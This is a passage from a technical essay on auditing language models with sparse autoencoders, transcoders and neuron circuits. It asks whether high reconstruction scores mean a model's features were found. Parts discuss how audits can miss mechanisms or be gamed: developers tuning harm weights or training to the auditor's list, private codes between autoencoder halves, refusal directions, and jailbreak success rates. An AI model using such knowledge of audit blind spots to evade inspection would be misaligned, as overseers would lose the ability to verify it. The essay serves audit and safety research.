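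Shah thought that even an explanation of a single behavior must include much of the model to reach 99%. Nanda expected the same with multiple-choice questions, because the factual knowledge they require is probably spread across many layers. Narrowing the task to one pair of prompts might not help either. Small biases that usually cancel out, such as favoring "John" over "Mary" because it is the more common name, would then affect the result and need explaining too. *Scaling Monosemanticity* acknowledges that a truly satisfactory analysis of safety-relevant features would probably involve understanding the circuits they belong to.

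Weighting features by importance would also be difficult if the danger were an unusual combination of ordinary variables. In a thought experiment in the comments, Bushnaq describes a network that draws animals using fifty variables, such as size, furriness and tail length. An SAE might find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", although the drawing part of the network uses only the fifty variables. Someone who set those variables by hand could make the network draw a unicorn, even if its training data contained none. If unicorns were the danger, no feature would deserve a high weight.

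Another commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that language models are different because they can do a huge number of tasks but do roughly one at a time. An SAE has too few features to give every task thousands of its own, so it may have to find the variables each task uses. If that is right, researchers might be able to explain one dangerous task without explaining the rest. The argument works better for a specialized task, like writing a particular kind of exploit, than for deception, which could draw on abilities the model uses everywhere.

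Wentworth argued more generally that if a small set of variables almost completely determines an outcome, researchers can rule out the influence of everything else without explaining it. They can test this by holding those variables fixed, changing the rest of the activation, and checking whether the outcome stays the same. He agreed that the outcomes must match very closely. For an audit, the researchers would also have to run the test on inputs that could trigger the danger.

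*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) argues that researchers should ask what happens when they manipulate a feature, and how reliably they can predict it, before asking what the feature represents. It compares this to approving a drug without knowing its effect on every molecular pathway. This is a good argument when the goal is to control a known behavior, but drug trials can miss rare side effects, and so can tests of known features.

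### What happens when a weighted score becomes a target

Once researchers train an SAE to do well on a measure, the measure can stop tracking what it was meant to. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) describes SAEs that minimize the KL divergence between the original and the spliced predictions instead of squared error. This puts the weight on what affects the output, but an SAE could learn to produce activations that differ from the originals and still lead later layers to the original predictions. Its features might then describe a different computation. Researchers can look for this by also checking the squared error and the activations in later layers.

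Weighting coverage by harm adds a conflict of interest. If a developer needs 95% coverage to release a model, it could argue for a lower weight on whatever it has failed to explain. In the example with two mechanisms, reducing the weight from 10 to 5 raises coverage from 91% to 95% without any new research. An auditor could prevent this by fixing the weights before seeing the results.

The developer might still train the SAE on the harms in the auditor's list. The auditor could detect this by keeping half the list secret and calculating coverage separately for each half. If coverage was 98% for the published harms and 60% for the secret ones, the 98% would be weak evidence about coverage of harms that neither the developer nor the auditor had thought of.

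## Whether a high score shows that the model's features have been found

An auditor could use an SAE as a catalog of what a model represents, reading its features and following up on any that look dangerous. This works only if the features are the model's own. The argument for a very high threshold is stronger if only the model's real features can accurately reconstruct its activations. Weighting features by importance also assumes that the features are the model's own, because there is no point in giving a high weight to a feature the model doesn't have.

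Nobody has a list of a real model's features to check against. Researchers instead make artificial data from features they chose, or deliberately stop an interpretation from finding the right features and see whether its score falls.

### Synthetic data with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, picked 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features. They made each artificial activation by switching on about 20 features at random, giving each a strength of around 1, and adding them up. They then trained SAEs that also had 3,200 features with about 20 active at a time, so the SAEs had the right size and sparsity.

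They measured recovery as the cosine similarity between each true feature and the SAE's nearest direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

In the first version of the data, each feature was active in one sample out of 160. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of the three, BatchTopK, learned a direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. It allows the same number of active features on every input, while the others have softer limits. Korznikov and colleagues think the hard limit makes the SAE less likely to learn a wrong set of features.

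Real features differ widely in how often they occur. In the second version, the most common features were active in about one sample out of 16, and the rarest in about one out of 316,000. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Someone who saw only the scores couldn't have known that TopK had found about five times as many features as the others. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

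The researchers drew the frequencies so that each tenfold range contains the same number of features. As a result, the most common 8% of features account for about 54% of the variance, and the rarest half account for less than 1%. An SAE could miss all 1,600 of those rare features and lose less than one percentage point of variance explained. Even a perfect copy of the most common 8% would fall well short of 71%, so the three weaker designs must have made up the difference with combinations of directions that stood in for features they hadn't found.

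Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, a set of synthetic data in which features are correlated in more structured ways. They trained each design with 20 and with 100 active features:

| Design and active features | Variance explained | Average cosine between true and learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka, 20 | 77.3% | 0.31 |
| BatchTopK, 20 | 79.9% | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka, 100 | 84.0% | 0.38 |
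| JumpReLU, 20 | 84.4% | 0.44 |
| JumpReLU, 100 | 88.9% | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK, 100 | 89.1% | 0.49 |
| TopK, 20 | 89.7% | 0.64 |
| TopK, 100 | 94.7% | 0.83 |

The researchers rightly present this as confirmation that high scores can go with poor recovery. But the two columns also rank the SAEs in the same order, except for one pair. On this data, variance explained was a good guide to which SAE was better but a poor guide to how well each one recovered the features. Scores of 89.1% and 89.7% went with average cosines of 0.49 and 0.64.

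An SAE with a better score can also recover fewer features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* describes SAEs trained on the tiny network mentioned earlier, which kept 22 of its 32 features. A TopK SAE with 4 active features recovered all 22. One with 13 active features had a reconstruction error about 34 times smaller, but recovered only 11%. The extra active features made it easier to reconstruct the activations without using the right directions. An auditor should therefore be suspicious of a better score that comes from letting more features be active.

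TopK also needs the right number of active features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites a synthetic experiment in which TopK recovered 98.4% of 128 features with 20 active features and 23.4% with 50. In a real model, nobody knows how many features are active at once.

### Matching directions that never activate

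An SAE feature can match a true feature almost perfectly and still be useless for monitoring, because it may never become active when the true feature is present. In the tiny network, the researcher found this failure in 17 of 22 matched features in a poorly trained SAE and 2 of 22 in a well-trained one. Some of the features that failed had a cosine of almost exactly 1 with their true features.

One cause is that a network can store two features as opposite directions along the same line. The recovery measure ignores sign, so one SAE direction can count as a match for both. But an SAE feature's activation can't be negative, so it is active for only one of the two. An auditor watching it would miss the other, although changing the model's activations along that direction could still control its output.

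The same researcher tried 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2 small and found matches for seven, one of which never activated. This sample is far too small to estimate a rate for real models.

### Whether synthetic features resemble real ones

The synthetic features of Korznikov and colleagues were independent of each other, had random directions, and needed only one direction each. The researchers argue that more realistic data would only be harder, since three of the four designs failed even in this simple setting. I don't think this follows, because their data was also unusually crowded, with 20 features active in 100 dimensions. The other 19 typically interfere with each feature by about √(19/100), or 0.44 of its strength. If 160 random directions were active in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the figure would be about 0.26, so real features might be easier to separate in this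 respect.

They could also be harder to find because of the SAE's design. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, point out that each design assumes a certain arrangement of concepts and can miss those that break the assumption. JumpReLU, for instance, needs a flat boundary between a concept and everything else, so it can miss concepts without one, such as those that depend on an activation's size as well as its direction. TopK gives every input the same number of active features, so it has trouble when concepts need different numbers of dimensions. A yes-or-no property may need one dimension, while role-playing a character could need many.

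Hindupur and colleagues confirmed both problems on artificial clusters of points, and found similar failures in a small language model trained on formal languages and in an image model. This is some evidence that the problems occur outside synthetic data, but we can't infer from it, or from the figure of 7% to 9%, what share of a large language model's features an SAE misses. The synthetic experiments show that an SAE can score fairly high while recovering features very poorly, but not how often this happens in practice.

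### Autoencoders with random parts

To test SAEs on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that were partly random:

- With a frozen decoder, the feature directions stayed random, and the SAE learned only when to use them.
- With a frozen encoder, each feature responded to a random pattern, and the SAE learned only its threshold and direction.
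- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

If the usual tests detect real features, the ordinary SAE should win easily. Here are the results for BatchTopK in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active features:

| Version | Variance explained | Recognizing a concept | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
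| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The concept test measures how accurately the single best feature identifies a concept such as sentiment or programming language, where guessing would score 0.5. The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, and checks whether other facts stay the same. In a further test, one language model describes each feature and another uses the description to predict which texts will activate it. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one.

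Trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the versions with random parts in all 30 comparisons, which covered different models, layers and designs. They did significantly better in only 21 comparisons on the concept test and 20 on the editing test. Variance explained was therefore the best of the three at detecting that an SAE had random parts. The claim in the paper's summary that the random versions match trained SAEs is much less true of variance explained than of the other two tests.

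Still, the frozen decoder is a more demanding baseline than the average activation. Random directions explain 57% of the variance, so an SAE that explains 85.2% accounts for about 66% of the variance that random directions leave unexplained. An auditor could ask for both figures, though the second would require training another SAE.

The soft-frozen result is harder to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that any given real feature has practically no chance of lying close enough to one of the random starting points for the SAE to represent it exactly. They suggest that the SAE succeeds by making small adjustments to nearly random directions and combining them well, though they don't claim to have confirmed this. In ordinary training, too, one SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, when most of its directions had barely moved, compared with 86% at the end.

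But a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting point can still have moved substantially toward a real feature. It can combine 0.8 of the starting direction with 0.6 of the feature's direction, which gives it a cosine of about 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE could therefore have learned a lot about real features, even though almost none would count as recovered if recovery required a cosine of 0.8 with the feature.

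The similar results on the other tests also have more than one explanation. An SAE with 73,728 features will have some that match a given concept by chance, and even with frozen directions it can learn when to activate them. In a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, every version of BatchTopK had an editing score between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test hardly distinguished between them there. These experiments therefore give little information about whether the trained SAEs found the model's real features. They do show that an SAE can pass several of the usual tests even when restrictions on its training keep it from freely learning those features.

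### How one direction can hide the error in the rest

The synthetic features all had similar strengths, but in many real models a single direction accounts for most of the variance. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan calculate how much this can inflate variance explained.

Let *w* be that direction's share of the total variance. Let *u*₁ be the fraction of its variance that the SAE leaves unexplained, and *u*₂ the fraction left unexplained in all the other directions together. The error splits neatly between them because they are perpendicular, so the total unexplained fraction is

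*u* = *w* × *u*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *u*₂

SAEs copy the dominant direction almost perfectly, so *u*₁ is close to zero and the first term nearly disappears. Dividing by 1 − *w* then gives

*u*₂ ≈ *u* / (1 − *w*)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, *w* is 99.888%, so 1/(1 − *w*) is about 890. The SAE leaves only 0.037% of the total variance unexplained, but multiplying by 890 gives 33% for the other directions. The approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in all nine models on which the researchers measured it. These are five of them:

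| Model | Variance in the dominant direction | Variance explained | Variance explained elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 67.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 74.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 79.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 78.3% |

Qwen has the highest score in the usual column and the lowest in the last one. An auditor who required 99% would have accepted its SAE and rejected both of Gemma's, which explain more of the variance outside the dominant direction. These SAEs were fairly small and trained on only five million tokens, so better ones might leave less than 33% unexplained. The formula applies to any SAE that reconstructs the dominant direction well.

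The dominant direction also affects which features an SAE finds. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the same activations from different random starting points, and ranked each SAE's features by how much removing each one raised the model's loss. If the highest-ranked features belonged to the model, they should appear in every SAE. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no match in another SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

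An SAE can reconstruct the same direction in many ways. It can use a single feature that points along it, or several that point partly along it and cancel out in other directions. Each training run produces a different set. Removing one feature upsets the cancellation and does a lot of damage, so the feature looks important even though another SAE doesn't have it.

Variance explained depends little on whether an SAE's features recur in another SAE. In a small change to training for GPT-2, the researchers added a penalty on the total strength of the active features, which is lower for one well-aligned feature than for several partly aligned ones. The share of the top 50 features that recurred in another SAE rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while variance explained stayed at 99.5% and the error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1%.

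### Correcting for the dominant direction

Delisle and Tan's main correction, described earlier, routes the dominant direction around the SAE. In the models with the problem, 4% to 39.5% of the top 50 features recurred before the correction, and 73% to 99.5% recurred after it. The unexplained variance outside the dominant direction fell from 33% to 22% in Qwen, but shrank by less than 5% in the other models. Even after the correction, only 44% to 68% of all an SAE's features recurred.

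For an existing SAE, they suggest leaving features that point partly along the dominant direction out of the ranking. This doesn't change the SAE, so variance explained stays the same. In a test on Pythia-1.4B, they tried to make the model switch between "is" and "are" by editing five of the top 50 features. The success rate was 0% with the original ranking and 32% with the corrected one. The gain was smaller for GPT-2 and Qwen, at 9% and 4%, and Gemma-2-2B stayed at about 65% because its original ranking was already fine.

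The effect is weak where no direction dominates. For Gemma-2-9B the multiplier is only 3.3. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where the largest direction holds 11% of the variance, the multiplier would be about 1.1. In that layer, 96% of the top features recurred without any correction.

Many published SAEs also avoid most of the problem because of how their developers prepare the activations. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 rescale each activation first. The unexplained fraction outside the dominant direction is 1.03 times the total unexplained fraction on the rescaled activations, compared with 10.9 times on the original ones. This ratio is typically 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2. For Qwen Scope, a published set of SAEs for Qwen models, it is about 99 on all activations but about 1.03 after removing the 0.8% with extreme sizes.

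The corrected score is still an average, so it can miss rare features too. A feature that disappears when the SAE is retrained is poor evidence of anything in the model, but one that recurs isn't necessarily real, because two SAEs with the same design can make the same mistake.

### Accurate copies from false descriptions

A natural language autoencoder rebuilds an activation from a written description of it. This offers another way to test what a high score means, because people can read the description and check it against the text. *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, a forum post from the summer 2026 group of the MATS research program, reports the results of training such an autoencoder on deliberately false descriptions.

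They used Anthropic's published code and Qwen2.5-7B. For the first stage of training, they replaced Claude's usual guesses about the model's thinking with nonsense, also written by Claude, that was related to the text but completely false. For an advertisement for a Latin American textile workshop, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. They then ran the main stage as usual and compared the result with a normally trained control. Another version of Claude split the final descriptions into separate claims and judged how many were true of the text:

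| | Normal descriptions | False descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the first stage | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the first stage | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders ended with almost the same score, although 99.3% of the claims from the second were implausible. The control is also worrying, because its variance explained rose during the main stage while its share of plausible claims fell by almost two thirds.

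Training did remove some kinds of bad material, though a false claim can survive if it helps to rebuild the activation. In another run, the researchers added a sentence to every description saying that Carthage must be destroyed. That sentence disappeared within the first 12% of the main stage, probably because it took up space without helping to rebuild the activation.

The researchers offer two hypotheses about how false descriptions could help rebuild the activation. One is that most of the help comes from a small amount of truth in them. Even when told to lie, Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, and an autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's normal descriptions, which is about those last words, reached 0.67. The other hypothesis is that the false claims vary consistently with the text, so the half of the autoencoder that rebuilds the activation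 can learn to decode them.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found evidence that both are possible. Using a published autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, Dingeto changed one specific claim in the descriptions at a time and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. The reconstruction got clearly worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. Rewording the descriptions hardly mattered, but hiding their content words ruined the reconstruction, so the score seems to depend on the general subject of the text. The 2% is a lower bound, since a similar check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

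To test the second hypothesis, Dingeto used synthetic stories and marketplace scenes whose facts were known exactly. In all five ordinary training runs, the two halves of the autoencoder developed a private code, in which false wording helped to rebuild the activation. When Dingeto replaced the second half with one trained separately, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. An auditor could use the same swap to look for private codes, but nobody has shown that such codes explain the result with false descriptions.

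That experiment used one small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents. Anthropic's autoencoder for the much larger Opus 4.6 produces far more accurate descriptions, with 64% of claims about the general theme judged plausible, even though it explains only 61% of the variance. But "plausible" means true of the text, and a plausible claim can still be wrong about what the model is computing. We therefore can't use the experiment to estimate how often descriptions from a large model are wrong about its computation. It does show that the reconstruction score alone isn't enough to decide whether to believe a description.

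### Scores and practical usefulness

An auditor might not care whether an SAE has found the real features, as long as a higher score means a more useful tool. *SAEBench*, a set of tests by Karvonen and colleagues, was designed partly to check whether it does. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* reports that the tests covered more than 200 SAEs and eight kinds of evaluation, and that better standard scores did not reliably come with better practical performance. SAEs that rebuilt activations more accurately with the same number of active features weren't reliably better at detecting concepts, keeping concepts separate, or having features that an AI could describe.

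A more useful SAE sometimes has a lower score. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* cites work by Saraswatula and Klindt, who rescaled the activations so that every direction had a similar variance. This made SAE features better at recognizing concepts but worse at reconstruction.

This evidence would count more strongly against variance explained if the practical tests were better. SAEs with random parts did nearly as well as trained ones on some of the same kinds of test, so flaws in the tests could partly explain a weak connection between variance explained and test results. Delisle and Tan also mention a 2026 study by Chanin, which found that several of the benchmark's measures are noisy or track the recovery of known features poorly.

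Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that researchers should report reconstruction, recovery of known features and effects on behavior separately. They also warn that how useful SAEs appear depends on what they are compared with. One study found that SAE features classified text better than a model's activations at the last token, but in another the advantage shrank when the researchers gave the competing method information from the whole text. An SAE feature can also be useful for controlling a model even if researchers are wrong about its role in the model's computation. Such usefulness may be enough to find a danger but not to rule one out.

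## What the unexplained part contains

An auditor could ignore whatever an SAE fails to explain if it were only noise that the model doesn't use. Researchers have tested this mostly on ordinary text, by looking for patterns in the reconstruction error and measuring how much it changes the model's predictions. Fewer experiments bear on whether safety-relevant behavior depends on the error.

### Patterns in the reconstruction error

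Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined 329 published SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They tried to predict each SAE's error from the original activation with a linear formula, which is a weighted sum of the activation's entries. With the best formulas, they accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length and 15% to 72% of the variation in its individual entries. They put the second figure at about half overall.

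An SAE that lacks some of the model's features would produce this pattern. Suppose a model represents "legal text" along one direction and the SAE has no feature for it. The error then includes that direction at the same strength as in the activation, so a linear formula can predict this part of the error perfectly. The limit on active features probably causes a different kind of error. If an SAE can use 60 features and 80 apply to a token, it has to drop 20. A linear formula can't predict the resulting error well, because which features the SAE drops depends on how strong the others are.

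Engels and colleagues studied the linear and nonlinear parts of SAE error separately. In the middle layers, SAEs with more features had less linear error, but the nonlinear error stayed about the same unless the SAE could also use more features at once. If this continues, adding features alone will never remove all the error. That would fit an earlier finding by Gao and colleagues that reconstruction error levels off above zero as SAEs grow.

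Engels and colleagues tested whether the model uses either part by adding each one back to the rebuilt activation and running the remaining layers of Gemma 2 9B. Each part lowered the loss roughly in proportion to its size, so the model does use both, at least on average over ordinary text.

It is less clear whether the nonlinear part contains features that a better SAE could find. When the researchers trained a new SAE on each part, it explained 46% of the variance for the linear part and 41% for the nonlinear part. The features from the nonlinear part were also about five percentage points worse on an automated test of whether a description predicts when they activate. These differences are modest, but explaining 41% of the variance is weak evidence of real features, because SAEs with frozen random directions explained 57% of the variance of ordinary activations in experiments by Korznikov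 and colleagues.

Larger SAEs also had their biggest errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. To a good approximation, the larger SAE's squared error was the smaller one's multiplied by a constant. If that constant were one half and the smaller SAE left 20% of the variance unexplained on average, the larger one would leave 10%. But on a token where the smaller SAE left 60% unexplained, the larger one would still leave 30%, which is more than the smaller SAE's average. A better average score may therefore still leave large errors on unusual inputs. An auditor can use a smaller SAE to predict, with little compute, which inputs a larger one will handle badly.

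Some of the error comes from how SAEs handle the dominant direction in the activations, and routing that direction around the SAE reduces that error. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that about 84% of the improvement in GPT-2 was on ordinary tokens, not on the few with enormous activations. Most of the gain remained when the SAE had one fewer active feature to compensate for the extra number being stored. The SAEs had apparently been using features on the dominant direction that they needed for other things.

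### Why SAE errors do more damage than random ones

In 2024, Wes Gurnee compared the SAE errors in GPT-2 small with random errors of the same length. The SAE errors changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence. If the SAE errors were random noise, both kinds should have had the same effect.

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) confirms the result but suggests that the comparison favored the random errors, which pointed equally in all directions, including many that real activations hardly use. The researchers then tried errors that followed the pattern of real activations, for example by moving an activation part of the way toward one from another text. These errors generally did damage closer to that of SAE errors. The damage was nearly the same in layer 6, but the match varied in other layers. Engels and colleagues say the follow-up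 work made the gap disappear, which is somewhat stronger than this paper's own conclusion.

A simplified example shows why the choice of random error matters so much. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 entries. Suppose only 170 perpendicular directions affect the predictions, all equally. A random error has about 22% of its squared length in those directions, so an error of the same size confined to them does about 4.5 times as much damage. Wang and colleagues found that the real sensitivities are far more uneven, but even this simple version produces a gap as large as Gurnee's.

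SAE errors therefore don't seem unusually destructive. They do about as much harm as moving the activation the same distance toward another text's activation, so they probably consist of the kinds of information the model normally uses. An auditor who estimated the importance of these errors by adding random noise to a model would underestimate it.

### What attribution graphs leave unexplained

Attribution graphs show the remainder explicitly, as error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues built theirs with cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. These are the results for their largest transcoders:

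| | Small 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Average reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

They also ran the 18-layer model with the transcoders in place of its MLPs, without correcting the transcoders' errors. The modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of the test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original model predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on all text would probably be higher. But an error of 11.5% per layer can add up to a large difference in the output.

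For one prompt, the graph built with cross-layer transcoders had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With ordinary transcoders, which each cover one layer, completeness was almost the same (0.78), but replacement was only 0.37. Longer paths probably explain much of the drop in replacement. On another prompt, the average path from the input to the output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with ordinary ones. If a fifth of the influence at every step came from error nodes, about 60% of the influence would trace back to the prompt over 2.3 steps, and about 44% over 3.7.

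The graphs people read usually explain less than the full graphs, because researchers prune them first. For a prompt about an acronym, the full graph had 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87. The default pruning left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, and heavier pruning left 27 nodes and a completeness of 0.58.

According to Ameisen and colleagues, error nodes arise partly because the transcoders are too small to have a feature for every concept the model knows. They could still identify an interesting mechanism in most of their published examples, but not in the scrambled request for password-stealing software. This didn't surprise them, because the text was so unlike ordinary prompts. People who try to get around a model's safeguards often write prompts of this kind. A review of attempts to reproduce the method, by researchers from five organizations and introduced by Lindsey, Nanda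 and McGrath, reports that in many cases error nodes are so common that they block the important circuits.

Some of what a graph leaves unexplained doesn't appear as an error node. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year World War II ended, with three dates to choose from. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature active on the tokens after option B, but not how it identified 1945 as correct. The model had used attention to pick out the right option, and the graph takes attention patterns as given. Graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity is the explanation. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and recognizing a famous name suppresses them. If a model complied with a dangerous request because something had suppressed its features for refusing, a standard graph might not show the suppression.

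Better scores don't reliably mean that the graph describes the model's own mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in the original model and the patched replacement model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over subsequent layers. Larger transcoders, which had lower reconstruction error, did slightly worse on this test. Lindsey and colleagues report an experiment in which further training of transcoders for GPT-2 reduced the KL divergence between the replacement model and the original from 0.33 to 0.20. The unexplained variance hardly changed, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

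### Errors that respond to changes in the model

Researchers often test an attribution graph by removing a feature and checking whether the effects match the graph's predictions. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) shows that, in two small Pythia models, these predictions can be badly wrong if the test holds the reconstruction error fixed. Li used SAEs that keep only the strongest 16 or 32 features at each token, and removing one feature changed which features the next layer's SAE selected in 74% to 89% of cases.

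These changes in selection can be misleading. Suppose the 16th and 17th strongest features are almost equal, and a tiny change in the activation reverses their order. One feature drops to zero and the other jumps from zero, so the rebuilt activation changes a lot although the real one has hardly changed. The reconstruction error must change by almost the same amount in the opposite direction, because the rebuilt activation and the error always add to the real activation. In Li's tests, the part of the rebuilt activation due to features entering or leaving the selection typically changed 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the real activation.

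Li then built a graph that predicts which features will enter and leave. For one pair of SAEs, this reduced the typical error in predicting feature strengths from 0.739 to 0.121. But when Li put the predicted strengths into the model and kept the old reconstruction error, the new graph was almost twice as inaccurate as the usual one at predicting the model's choice of verb, and worse than assuming that nothing would change.

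So part of the remainder only compensates for sudden jumps in the SAE's own output and contains no hidden mechanism of the model. The problem nearly disappeared in an SAE without a fixed number of active features. Where it occurs, auditors should let the error change along with everything else when they test an intervention.

### Circuits made of individual neurons

Another option is to do without SAEs and transcoders. Each MLP computes many numbers, called neurons, and combines them into its output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the number of neurons a circuit needs depends on where one looks and how one ranks the neurons. Researchers had mostly assumed that a circuit would need too many neurons to be readable.

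One study tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, such as whether "The parents" should continue with "are" or "is". It ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the top ones, and fixed the rest at their average activations. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and fixing only those neurons removed nearly all of it. Circuits built from the MLP's combined output needed about a hundred times as many parts. SAE circuits could be about as small as the neuron circuits, but they were allowed to include the SAE's error term as a part.

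A neuron circuit has no error term because it uses the model's own activations rather than a reconstruction of them. This helps an auditor because everything the circuit leaves out belongs to a particular neuron. The auditor can look up that neuron, restore it to its normal value or test it separately, but can do nothing comparable with an error node.

But we can list the parts without understanding them. Arora and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found 257 neurons with a substantial effect on the answer. They picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activity altered the model's answer as expected for five of the six groups. This account is convincing, but it leaves out the other 234 neurons. Even for the chosen 23, the descriptions, which a language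 model wrote, don't always match the group. One neuron in the "Dallas" group is described as mainly about Houston.

The 257 neurons also exclude neurons with small effects, because the researchers used a cutoff of 0.5% of the total. If a hundred neurons each contributed 0.4%, the circuit would omit all of them, even though they contributed 40% together. Including the connections between neurons makes the circuit much larger. In the verb test, preserving just over 80% of the model's preference required about 100,000 connections.

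Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Like Ameisen and colleagues, they treat attention patterns as fixed when they trace a circuit. Their method therefore removes one source of uncertainty, the quality of the reconstruction, but leaves most of the interpretation to be done.

### Refusal and jailbreaks

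The experiments so far concern ordinary text and simple tasks. Refusal is more relevant to an audit, since developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and researchers can easily locate it. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes earlier work by Arditi and colleagues, who found a single direction in activation space that is highly effective at making a model refuse more or less often. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds somewhat different directions for different kinds of refusal, but strengthening any of them has much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

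The forum post *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports that SAEs trained on web text had no feature for the refusal direction, despite its influence. The researchers tried to rebuild the direction in Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chatbot, from SAE features, but found no combination that was both small and interpretable. The feature most closely related to refusal was too broad, and it controlled refusals less well than the direction itself. SAEs trained on chat data did better in both respects.

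This shows that a behavior can be easy to find in a model and still be hard to find in an SAE. An average score would give no warning of this, because web text contains few examples of a chatbot refusing a request. But the post doesn't establish that refusal was in the reconstruction error. The researchers say the SAE might have missed the relevant concepts or split them up among many features. If it split them up, a model with the SAE spliced in could refuse as usual, but an auditor who went through the features one at a time would fail to notice what they did together. The results also come from an interim report on one very small model. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* cites other work in which researchers did find SAE features that activate the refusal direction.

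Splicing can greatly affect whether a model's safeguards hold. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, spliced published SAEs into models from four families. The success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse, fell by up to a factor of five. The size of the effect changed steadily with the number of active features.

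The spliced model was therefore safer than the original in this respect. That helps someone who plans to deploy it, but an auditor who tested only the spliced model would think the original much harder to jailbreak than it is. This doesn't mean that the remainder contained a mechanism for obeying jailbreaks. Some of these attacks are character sequences that a program has tuned to a model's exact internals, and a small disturbance might be enough to stop them from working. Saiyed and colleagues favor a similar explanation, in which forcing the activation through a few features makes it harder to search for a successful attack.

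### Whether the explained part is enough to detect harm

Probes offer a way to measure how much safety-relevant information an SAE loses. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight and adds up the results. If *w* is the list of weights, *x* the activation, *x̂* the rebuilt activation and *δ* the reconstruction error, then

probe score = *w*·*x* = *w*·*x̂* + *w*·*δ*

The first term comes from the explained part and the second from the remainder. An auditor can calculate both for a set of prompts and see which one separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. Variance explained cannot replace this test, because the probe's direction may account for only a tiny share of the variance.

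Most studies make a rougher comparison, between a probe trained on the activations and one that uses only SAE features. In 2025, Google DeepMind made this comparison for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and SAE features mostly failed to beat an ordinary probe on unfamiliar data. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested whether probes could use Gemma 2's activations to predict if a question is answerable, and probes on the residual stream outperformed SAE features here too.

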